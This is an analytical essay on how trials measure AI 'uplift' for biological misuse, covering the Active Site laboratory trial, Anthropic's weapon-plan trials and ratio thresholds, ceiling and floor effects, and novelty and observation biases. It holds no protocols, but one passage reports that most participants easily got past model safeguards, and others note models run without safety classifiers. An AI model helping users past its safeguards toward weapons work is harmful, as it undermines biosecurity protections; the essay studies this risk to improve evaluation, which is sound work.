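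On most sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used AI. In molecular biology, it scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some may have lost marks by overruling correct answers. But on a set of very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants found questions from this set posted in full online, which may have helped them.

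### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

In the Active Site trial, by contrast, AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the core laboratory sequence. Hong and colleagues see this as a gap between in silico tests and practical usefulness. They estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task in their workflow by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At a starting accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

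Laboratory work may require hands-on skills that AI can't easily teach. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, argues that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. Participants in the Active Site trial had to handle equipment and keep cells alive, which people may learn to do better by watching someone than by reading instructions. That may be why both groups valued YouTube so highly.

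But the results for individual tasks don't divide simply into mental and manual work. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which takes careful handling, and the AI group succeeded at it about six days earlier. That group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, all except finishing the molecular cloning task. For that task, participants needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, so it was at least partly bad advice that held them back.

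Question sets may also suit language models unusually well. Test questions describe the whole problem in technical language, and many list the possible answers. A novice can paste a question into a chatbot and copy the reply. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which details mattered and describe them. If this is the main explanation, AI should help less with written work when people have to define the problem themselves.

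The long virology assignment, on which AI gave no benefit, is weak evidence for this. Only 15 people did it, and both groups received a paper that contained much of what they needed, so the AI group had less to gain. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. Both trials used leading models from the same three companies in 2025. Active Site used versions without the usual safety classifiers, which if anything should have made it easier for its participants to get help. In the other trial, nearly 90% of participants who had AI reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

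The participants differed more. About half of Active Site's participants studied biological sciences, so they may have had less to gain from basic explanations than Scale AI's English and film graduates. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on prior experience with biology or language models, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Differences between participants could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

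A single trial could separate these explanations by giving the same people several tests. Researchers would randomly assign AI access, then ask everyone to answer questions about a harmless laboratory procedure, write their own plan for it, and carry it out:

- If the AI group answered the questions much better but wrote no better plans, the question format would be the likely reason for the gap.
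- If its plans were better too but it did no better in the laboratory, practical skill would be the likely obstacle.
- If AI hardly helped even with the questions, the difference between the original trials probably came from their participants or models.

The team could also give a correct, expert-written plan to a random half of each group before the laboratory work. If people still failed with the plan, better advice alone would not be enough for them to succeed. If many more succeeded, a future model that gave reliable advice might produce large uplift in the laboratory, even if current models did not.

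### Routes to harm that a trial leaves out

A test closer to the real task can create the opposite problem. A realistic trial is expensive, so it usually covers only one way of causing harm, and readers may take a null result as reassurance about all of them. Active Site tested whether novices could carry out one workflow by themselves. We can infer little from the result about teams, other biological agents, or people who get someone else to do the laboratory work.

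*From Protocol to Pipette* describes one such route, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. The novice wouldn't need the practical skills that the Active Site trial tested, so their written design would be close to the real task, and the in silico results would be more relevant than the null laboratory result. Neither trial tested this route from beginning to end. Success would also depend on whether the laboratory noticed what the customer was asking for.

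The choice of route can change a trial's result. In Amazon's trial, only the radiological plans met the company's rule for material uplift, so a trial of biological plans alone would have found none.

A broad test isn't a complete solution either, because an average can hide the most dangerous route. Schools have good reason to want an average, since pupils need the whole curriculum, but an attacker needs only one route that works. Suppose that novices have a 2% chance of success on each of five routes without AI, and that AI raises this to 22% on one route and doesn't change the others. A trial that tested only one of the other four would find no uplift, and an average over all five would show a gain of 4 percentage points, but an attacker who chose the best route would gain 20 points.

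Researchers should report each route separately, say which ones they left out, and account for the larger number of comparisons. In some trials, they could let participants choose their own route, because AI might help people pick a feasible plan as well as carry one out.

### When a proximal test is the right choice

Sims and colleagues argue that education researchers should use tests closely matched to the treatment more often, partly because few school trials are large enough to detect typical effects on broad tests. One of their examples is a programme that tried to improve children's writing by making their handwriting more automatic. Two trials found no clear benefit for writing in general. The programme hadn't made children write faster either, so the first step in the theory had failed. A smaller experiment on handwriting speed could have shown this sooner and at lower cost.

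Wolf and Harbatkin, however, question whether policymakers, whose job is to improve results on independent tests, should rely on tests written by people with a stake in a programme. Both positions are reasonable. A proximal test is the right way to find out whether a treatment does what its designers intended, but a school deciding whether to buy a programme needs to know how much it will help pupils overall.

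In misuse trials, a proximal test is useful when it measures a step that everyone following a given route must complete. If AI doesn't help with that step, and unassisted novices almost never manage it, AI is unlikely to help them complete the route. But the null result has to be precise, and it doesn't apply to routes that avoid the step. A positive result is less conclusive, because people may still fail at a later step.

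Proximal tests also give earlier warning. Most people may fail a long task even when AI helps them get much further through it, and results for intermediate steps can reveal that progress. Laboratory results can also arrive late. Active Site published its results about six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A developer that finds large uplift on a necessary step may have to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a full laboratory trial.

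## Ceilings and floors in scores

A test can measure the right outcome and still miss a difference if it is too easy or too hard for the people who take it. In a ceiling effect, most people score near the top, so those with AI have little room to do better. In a floor effect, the test is so hard that people who nearly succeeded get the same zero as people who never got started.

Ceilings became more common in US school tests as education policy concentrated on getting pupils to a basic standard. Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, studied how ceilings affect value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test scores. A teacher whose pupils already get nearly every question right can't raise their marks much, however good the teaching is. Ceilings made almost no difference to the estimates over a wide range of severity, but ceilings as low as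 those in minimum-competency tests changed them significantly.

An invented example helps explain why mild ceilings do so little harm. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 and AI would add 10 marks to everyone's score without a cap, but the test caps scores at 100.

| Control average if there were no ceiling | Controls who score the maximum | Measured gain in marks | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 9.9 | 0.50 |
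| 80 | 16% | 7.7 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 50% | 4.0 | 0.40 |

The gain in marks shrinks much faster than d, because the ceiling also reduces the spread of scores. Marks are therefore more misleading than d here, although they were the safer measure under range restriction. The drop in d still matters, because detecting an effect of 0.40 as reliably as one of 0.50 takes almost 60% more participants. A floor has the same effect at the bottom of the scale.

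### Why a ratio has a maximum

The ratio of the AI group's result to the control group's also has a ceiling. Because the AI group can't average more than 100%, the ratio can't exceed 100 divided by the control percentage. If 37% of the control group succeed, the ratio can reach only about 2.7, even if everyone who uses the AI succeeds, whereas it can reach 20 if 5% of the control group succeed.

Because success rates cannot exceed 100%, comparing them by ratio can put results in a strange order. Suppose a developer treats a ratio of 5 or more as dangerous. A model that raises success from 5% to 25% would meet that threshold, but one that raises it from 37% to 100% would not, even though everyone who uses the second model succeeds.

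Anthropic used ratio thresholds in its 2025 planning trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that a ratio of 5 or more, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

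| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone in the AI group had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4, short of the threshold of 5. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages, its threshold of 80% was also impossible to reach, because the difference could not have exceeded 75 percentage points. If it means the AI group's own score, the AI group could have reached it by averaging 80%, which is a ratio of 3.2.

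The figure of 5 came from an analysis of the real threat. A novice's chance of carrying out a real attack without AI is presumably tiny, so it could easily rise fivefold. Anthropic called a similar threshold for a written test conservative, since writing a plan doesn't require the laboratory skills, materials and persistence that an attack would. That is a fair point about difficulty, but the control group already got a quarter of the marks on the written test, which left the ratio much less room to grow. On a slightly easier test, with the control group at 36%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio below 2.8, so the rule would have classed every model as acceptable.

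The lower threshold was more useful. Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.53 was close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures. It was right to be cautious, because the ratio was very imprecise. Anthropic reports the control and Opus 4 averages as plus or minus 13 points each. If that is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is a margin of error, the interval is wider. A control average of 22% would have put the ratio above 2.8 with no change in the AI group. In a control group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would have been enough to cause this.

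A later series of trials, in which PhD-level scientists wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, came even closer to a threshold. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 between the average scores of model users and controls would be an important signal, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Its users averaged 66.8%, which implies a control average of about 34%. If the control average had been half a point lower, the ratio would have been 2.

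In the same series, users of the older Opus 4 averaged 49.8%, which was 1.82 times the control group's score. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the gain grew by almost half, from about 22 points to about 33, while the ratio rose by only 8%. Both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and the extra time helped the control group as well. A higher control score lowers the maximum possible ratio, so giving everyone more time can make a model look safer even if the model adds more points.

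The odds ratio has no maximum, but it is easy to misread. A simpler solution is to keep the plain ratio of scores and add a fixed threshold for the AI group's result. Anthropic did this in the Opus 4.5 trial, where fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the AI group would also have counted as a signal, however the control group did. The ratio is useful when unassisted success is rare, and the threshold covers cases in which the control group does too well for the ratio to be large.

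### Why so few people finished in the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial had a floor effect. Its planners had expected AI to double the share of people who completed the core sequence of three laboratory tasks, but very few people in either group did.

| Task | Expected, internet | Expected, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
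| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A primary outcome that requires several successes is especially likely to hit a floor. If half the participants can do each of three unrelated tasks, 12.5% will do all three. If only a quarter can do each task, the figure drops to 1.6%. The planners allowed for some overlap between the people who would succeed at cell culture and at virus production, but they greatly overestimated success at cloning and virus production. In a separate survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records also overestimated completion rates, predicting 12% and 27%.

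The team had recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting the difference it expected. Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, and found only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that AI nearly doubled the share of people who could complete the sequence, from 6.6% to about 12%.

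Even with the floor, the trial would probably have detected an effect as large as its planners hoped for. They expected a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is an odds ratio of about 2.9, and Hong and colleagues put the trial's power to detect an odds ratio of 3 at 73%. The null result is therefore reasonable evidence against an effect of that size, but it provides little evidence about a smaller one, which could still matter for biosecurity.

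### What the finer measures showed

All 144 people who didn't complete the sequence get the same score on the primary outcome, whether they failed at the first step or the last. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at smaller achievements.

Cell culture had neither a floor nor a ceiling, and the AI group's success rate was about 14 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 28.1). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant (P = 0.025). But this comparison leaves out people who quit, so the result for everyone deserves more weight.

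The team had also registered an intermediate milestone for each task. The AI group was ahead on three of the four milestones after the preliminary task and almost level on the other, but none of the differences was significant. Most of these milestones came late in their tasks, so the floor affected them too.

For more detail, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group led on 21 of them, but the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group in which more people get started will tend to stay ahead. The same people also worked on all four tasks. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is suggestive evidence of a benefit, though some early steps were small achievements, such as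 requesting materials that might be the wrong ones.

Finer measures can give a trial much more power. If AI doubles completion from 5% to 10%, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 40% of the control group reach an earlier step, and AI raises the odds of reaching it by the same factor as the odds of completion, about 110 people per group are enough.

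The danger is that researchers may report only the most favourable measures. For virus production, the AI group scored 13.0% on the registered milestone and the internet group scored 13.2%. The later breakdown into steps used a lower cut-off for a similar achievement, and the AI group was ahead on that measure. Hong and colleagues reported both results, but a less careful team could have published only the second.

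They also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach the old one. They did this after the laboratory work had finished but before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour AI. That is a good way to deal with a floor that nobody foresaw. A team that expects a floor should register the steps in advance, along with a single measure of progress through them. It can still explore other measures, but should treat the results as hypotheses for the next trial to test.

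### Who had a workable plan?

Step-by-step records can also show why people failed, if the steps are coded correctly. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, rechecked the cloning task using the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right components from a larger set and then a suitable method of assembling them, which could be done entirely on a computer.

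The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. But many of them had requested several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

| AI group | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | Not checked | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |

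In the original figures, only 21% of those who seemed ready for the hands-on work succeeded, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked and 17 had one that could. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded.

So the cloning results no longer suggest that hands-on skill was the main barrier. They don't show that it was a minor one either, since more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper bound on the hands-on success rate. People who got a good plan from the models may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and the others might have failed even with the right components. The coding may also exaggerate the planning problem because it used each person's last attempt. Someone who started with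 a workable plan, made a practical mistake and then switched to a bad plan would count as having planned badly.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, a success rate roughly 1.75 times the internet group's. The assumption is generous, but it shows that bad advice could have hidden a fair amount of uplift.

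In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others at SecureBio (2026) argue that people overestimate how much laboratory inexperience protects against misuse. They think discussions of tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, confuse two kinds of skill. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

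The distinction is useful, and the cell culture results fit it, because even in the internet group, more than half succeeded within eight weeks without a teacher. The time estimates are weaker evidence because they draw on the writers' own laboratory experience. Jia and colleagues also point to the large number of students who learn these skills, but most students have instructors, and people who choose to study biology may be better at it than average.

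Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift because 2026 models give better advice, which is plausible. But their reanalysis doesn't measure that uplift, because nobody used a 2026 model in the laboratory and there was no new control group. A novice with correct advice might still misread it, ignore it or make mistakes carrying it out. The reanalysis is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it doesn't provide a new estimate to replace the trial's result.

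### When the model does better alone

A different ceiling appears when a model can do most of a task without help. A user who copies its answers gets the same score as the model alone. The user can improve on that score only by correcting the model's mistakes, and may lower it by overruling the model when it is right.

Let m be the share of questions the model gets right alone. If the user overrules a share a of its correct answers and fixes a share f of its wrong ones, their joint score is

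m(1 − a) + (1 − m)f

The user improves the score only if (1 − m)f is greater than ma. Suppose that a user wrongly overrules 5% of correct answers and fixes 25% of wrong ones:

| Model alone | Model and user | Effect of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 70% | 74% | +4 points |
| 90% | 88% | −2 points |

The user is equally careful in each row, but a better model leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil. When the model alone scores above about 83%, this user lowers the score. This may partly explain why models often outscored the novices who used them on in silico tasks.

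In Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working alone, a ratio of about 2.5, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card. A perfect score of 1 would have given a ratio of 3.7, but biologists could have exceeded 2.5 only by improving on the model's own work.

A trial like this may measure users' judgement more than the model's ability. If a new model is better than the last but its users overrule it more often, the measured uplift could stay the same. That shouldn't reassure developers, because users can learn to trust a model that is usually right. Developers should therefore report the score the model gets on its own next to the assisted score, at least for tasks done on a computer, since laboratory tasks still need a person to do the physical work.

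One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could replace scarce specialists. A developer can test for this by comparing the model directly with specialists. Measuring how much specialists improve when given the model doesn't test whether it could replace them.

### Harder tasks, pilots, milestones and time

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy for a ceiling. On many of the cyber benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores were close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that this could hide how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws). Newer, harder benchmarks made the gap visible. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models had also quickly approached perfect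 scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

In an uplift trial, a task hard enough to challenge the newest model may leave the control group with almost no successes. A safer design uses tasks of varying difficulty, including some that perhaps a fifth of unassisted people can do and some that hardly any can.

A large enough pilot can detect a floor before the main trial starts. Active Site had run pilot tests and consulted experts, but both made the tasks look easier than they were. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots or longer trials. A pilot meant only to measure how many people succeed without AI doesn't need an AI group. Suppose the team had first tested 30 people with internet access alone, and had planned to redesign the trial if no more than two finished. With a true completion rate of 6.6%, they would have caught the problem about 68% of the time. If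 the planners' figure of 18.8% had been right, they would have redesigned the trial unnecessarily only about 6% of the time. The drawback is delay, because developers would have plenty of time to release new models during an eight-week pilot followed by an eight-week trial.

Graded milestones don't lengthen the trial and are probably the best protection against a floor effect. They work only if some come early enough for many participants to reach them. Each should also represent real progress towards the final outcome. Otherwise, the trial may show uplift on the early steps of a task that nobody can finish.

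Time to completion is most useful when many people succeed, because it can separate fast successes from slow ones. It added little information about Active Site's core sequence, because almost no one in either group finished. If those who didn't finish are counted as having used all the available time, the two groups' average times differed by only 0.1 days.

Active Site's preliminary task, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, was much easier. About 82% of the AI group and 78% of the internet group passed, but their median times were 2.0 and 3.1 days. The AI group did better in a test comparing the pattern of successes over time (P = 0.016), but there was no clear difference in average times when people who never passed were included (P = 0.36). A team that plans to use time as an outcome should therefore choose the analysis in advance. It should also explain why speed matters for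 the threat it is studying, since an extra day may make little difference to an attacker with no deadline.

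## Novelty, being observed and expecting to do better

A trial with a fair control condition, suitable participants and a well-chosen test can still mislead because people know they are in it. Participants given a chatbot may work harder because it is new, because researchers are watching, or because they expect it to help. Participants told they won't get one may also change how hard they try.

A novelty effect comes from a tool being new, and fades as users get used to it. A Hawthorne effect comes from being studied, whether or not there is a new tool. An expectancy effect comes from what people believe the treatment will do. Some people in control groups try harder to show they can manage without the treatment (compensatory rivalry), and others lose heart because they feel they have missed out (resentful demoralisation).

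| Reaction | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Novelty makes AI users keener | Too high as an estimate of lasting uplift |
| Being studied changes behaviour | Little bias if both groups get the same attention; too high if the AI group gets more |
| AI users expect to do better | Usually too high as an estimate of what the model itself adds, but too low if they trust bad answers |
| The control group tries harder | Too low |
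| The control group gives up | Too high |

Random assignment doesn't prevent any of this, because people are reacting to the trial itself.

### Clark's argument about new media

In 1983 the American education researcher Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared lessons using newer media, such as television and computers, with ordinary lessons. He concluded that media don't influence learning. *The “Media Debate”*, a chapter in an online textbook, quotes his comparison of media to trucks, which deliver groceries but don't change anyone's nutrition. Clark thought that when a study favoured a new medium, the lessons had usually differed in some other way too. The new lessons might have used a better teaching method, their designers might have put more work into them, or pupils might have paid more attention because the equipment was new.

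His evidence for novelty was that the gains shrank with longer use. James Kulik and colleagues had reviewed studies of computer-based teaching in secondary schools and found an average effect of 0.56 in studies lasting up to four weeks, 0.30 in those lasting five to eight weeks, and 0.20 in longer ones. *Multimedia and learning* describes the same pattern in analyses of nearly 40 studies, where the advantage over classroom lectures fell fairly strongly after eight weeks.

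A fading novelty effect would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between short and long studies. A team with only three weeks is more likely to teach one narrow topic and write its own test on it. Effects are about twice as large on researchers' own tests as on standardised ones, so an effect of 0.28 on a standardised test could appear as 0.56 in a short study that used its own test. That would account for most of the decline without any novelty effect. Testing the same pupils repeatedly over several months would give much better evidence than comparing different studies.

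Robert Kozma, the best-known defender of media research, argued that researchers had failed to find a link between media and learning largely because they sorted media by surface features and compared test scores, without examining how people learned from each medium. His argument is a fair reply to the claim that media never matter, though it doesn't explain why the gains shrank. It also applies to chatbots, which can answer a learner's own questions, making the medium hard to separate from the teaching method. In the Active Site trial, success rates alone couldn't show why AI had failed to help with molecular cloning. Researchers had to read the transcripts to find out how often the models had given bad advice.

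A biosecurity team wants to know the total effect of access to a model, so it has less reason than Clark to separate the medium from the method. But it should care whether the effect lasts, because an attacker could use a model for months, while many written uplift trials take hours or days.

### What the Hawthorne studies found

The Hawthorne effect takes its name from a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. In the textbook version, output rose whenever the researchers changed the lighting or other conditions, because the workers knew someone was studying them. Jones (1992) re-examined the original data and found little or no evidence of this effect.

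The rises have more ordinary explanations. Scientific American's *The Hawthorne effect* points out that the researchers always changed the lights on a Sunday, and that workers produced more on Mondays anyway. A later increase coincided with the Great Depression, when workers were afraid of losing their jobs.

Education researchers had meanwhile started adding special control groups to their trials to guard against the effect. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) found 86 such studies. Some gave the control group extra attention, some gave it a substitute activity, and some told its members they were in an experiment. In a study of physical training, for example, the control group did sedentary activities.

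The review could compare the special control groups with untreated ones in 38 of the studies. If attention, activity or awareness improved results, the special groups should have done better. On average they scored only 0.01 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.08. The real treatments had an average effect of 0.20. None of the three types of special control made a clear difference, and neither did the age of the participants.

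Adair and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop calling any single source of error "the Hawthorne effect". Their result is good evidence against a large effect of the kind these studies tried to control, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Even an effect of 0.08 would be most of the typical effect in Kraft's collection of school trials. The untreated pupils may also have known that researchers were studying them, in which case the comparison would miss any effect of that knowledge.

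Adair and colleagues suspected that bias was more likely to come from participants' expectations, or their guesses about the purpose of the experiment, but their own figures give this little support. In the 17 studies where the experimenter had given participants an expectation, the special control groups averaged 0.01 standard deviations below the untreated ones. However, participants may not have believed what they were told to expect.

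Being watched sometimes changes behaviour. The World Bank describes a study in Tanzania that used patients' reports to track the quality of care at clinics through a day. Quality was roughly steady until the research team arrived, then rose sharply. The clinicians probably already knew how to give better care and made more effort when someone was looking. Novices in a laboratory can't improve as easily by trying harder, because they often don't know what they are doing wrong. Observation also affects both groups in an uplift trial, so it should bias the comparison only if researchers watch or help one group more, or if AI helps careful people more than careless ones.

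### Control groups that try harder or give up

In one evaluation of educational broadcasting, the control class scored higher than the classes that received the broadcasts. Irvine and Zdep (1970), in *A reverse Hawthorne effect in educational evaluation*, concluded that the control teacher had worked harder because she was unhappy at not being chosen. This is a single case, and the motive is inferred, but it shows how a useful treatment could appear harmful.

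Participants in an uplift trial could react the same way. Someone without AI might be determined to beat the people who have it, or might see little point in struggling with a task that a chatbot could explain. Trials in which each person works both with and without AI don't avoid the problem, because people can put off or neglect the tasks they have to do unaided.

Active Site's trial shows little sign of either reaction. The researchers excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and nearly equal numbers in the two groups left early or missed too many sessions. Both groups also reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. The questionnaire answers are only self-reports, but a control group that had largely given up would probably have had more dropouts or reported less effort.

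### What blinding can fix

People who use a chatbot for eight weeks know they are using it, so researchers can't blind participants to whether they have AI, although they can blind patients to whether a pill contains a drug. Researchers can still blind the people who assess the results, as Hong and colleagues did in the Active Site trial. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Two coordinators who knew which group each participant was in collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both groups before assessing them.

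Blinding assessors to group assignment prevents them from favouring the group they expect to do better. It doesn't affect how long participants keep trying or how many attempts they make. If enthusiasm for AI leads someone to make a fourth attempt and it works, a blinded assessor will correctly record a success.

Blinding is less reliable for written work, because graders may recognise a chatbot's style. A team can check this by asking graders to guess which group wrote each answer. If they are right much more often than chance, that suggests the blinding has partly failed, although they may just be assuming that the better answers came from people with AI.

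Researchers can blind participants more easily when both groups have AI. A trial comparing a new model with last year's can use the same interface for both models and hide their names. Users may still notice that one is slower or makes more mistakes, but they won't start with different expectations.

In a trial with an internet-only group, researchers can use an active control, which gives that group an activity similar to the AI group's in time, attention and novelty. While the AI group learns to use chatbots, the control group could take an equally long course on searching scientific databases and get a new collection of laboratory videos. Staff would spend the same time with each group. In *The Placebo Control Group*, Adair, Sharpe and Huynh (1990) reviewed such groups in education. They thought the groups closest to a true placebo were those for which researchers had both described the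 substitute activity and considered attention.

Active Site gave both groups its course in language models. Half the participants therefore learned a skill they then couldn't use, which may have made some feel they were missing out.

An active control can also be too helpful. In 16 of the 86 studies in the 1989 review, the special control group received a substantial part of the real treatment. In a misuse trial, a good course on finding laboratory protocols might teach novices things they would never have learned alone, which would shrink the measured uplift. An active control therefore works best as a third group alongside the ordinary internet group. The difference between the two groups without AI would show how much the training and attention matter. Special controls have made little difference in education, so the extra group is probably worth adding only when the AI group gets much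 more training or contact with staff than the internet group.

### Belief is not performance

In weeks 2 and 8 of the trial, Active Site asked participants how AI affected their chances of success and the time and number of attempts they needed. The AI group rated the help it was getting, and the internet group rated the help it thought it would have got from AI. Between the two surveys, the AI group's ratings fell while the internet group's rose.

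Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models' limitations, since the two groups found the work about equally hard. That is plausible for the AI group, which received a lot of wrong advice about cloning, but it can't explain the rise in the internet group, whose members weren't using the models. Those participants had spent weeks on difficult tasks and could easily imagine an assistant that would have solved their problems.

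Participants can't know how much AI helped them because they can't see how they would have done without it. The AI group was losing confidence in AI even though it did better at cell culture than the group without AI, succeeding more often and needing a median of three attempts instead of four. If the team had relied on the surveys, it would have concluded that AI was becoming less or more useful depending on which group it asked.

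METR's first developer trial found an even clearer gap between belief and performance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

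| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards thought they had needed 80, but they took about 119. The measured times came from the developers' own records, which contradicted their impression of AI. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at judging tasks in general.

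The developers may have felt faster because the work was easier. Some told Becker and colleagues that using AI took less effort, and screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and more of it waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing visible. An expectancy effect can also work against the treatment. The developers' optimism may have slowed them down by leading them to use AI on work they could have done faster alone. Some developers said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but they slowed down by about as much as the others.

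METR (2025) later wrote that people's poor estimates of AI's effect were a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Even then, developers who thought they had saved 20% of their time would have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

### What METR has found since

METR measured the slowdown in experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and it now thinks AI probably speeds developers up. Its second trial suggested a speedup, but the size is uncertain because so many developers avoided working without AI.

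Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be true, because a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not have been worth a week's work.

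METR has reason to think that even the lower figures may be too high. It examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them either more accurate or too cautious.

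Output data don't rely on self-reports, but they have other weaknesses. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Concision is a concern because developers in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more code with AI for tasks of the same expected length, even though they worked more slowly. But if AI-assisted code is only 47% longer, adjusting for this still leaves a more than fivefold increase. The 2025 developers' mistake about their own speed is no reason to think that people who report large gains in 2026 are also slower.

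### Novelty against practice

A short trial may overstate lasting uplift because people are excited about a new tool, or understate it because they haven't learned to use it well. Suppose AI adds 4 marks to a beginner's score and 12 to a fully practised user's, and every four weeks of use closes half of the remaining gap. Suppose also that novelty adds 6 marks at first, a bonus that halves every two weeks.

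| Weeks of use | Gain from the model | Gain from novelty | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Novelty accounts for more than half of the measured gain at the start and almost none by week 8. The gain itself hardly changes over those eight weeks, so a team might wrongly conclude that neither novelty nor practice matters.

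Novelty is probably becoming less important because fewer participants are new to chatbots. Around half of the students in OpenAI's early trial already used language models every day. A different kind of tool, such as an agent that runs laboratory software, could still be novel to people who are used to chatbots.

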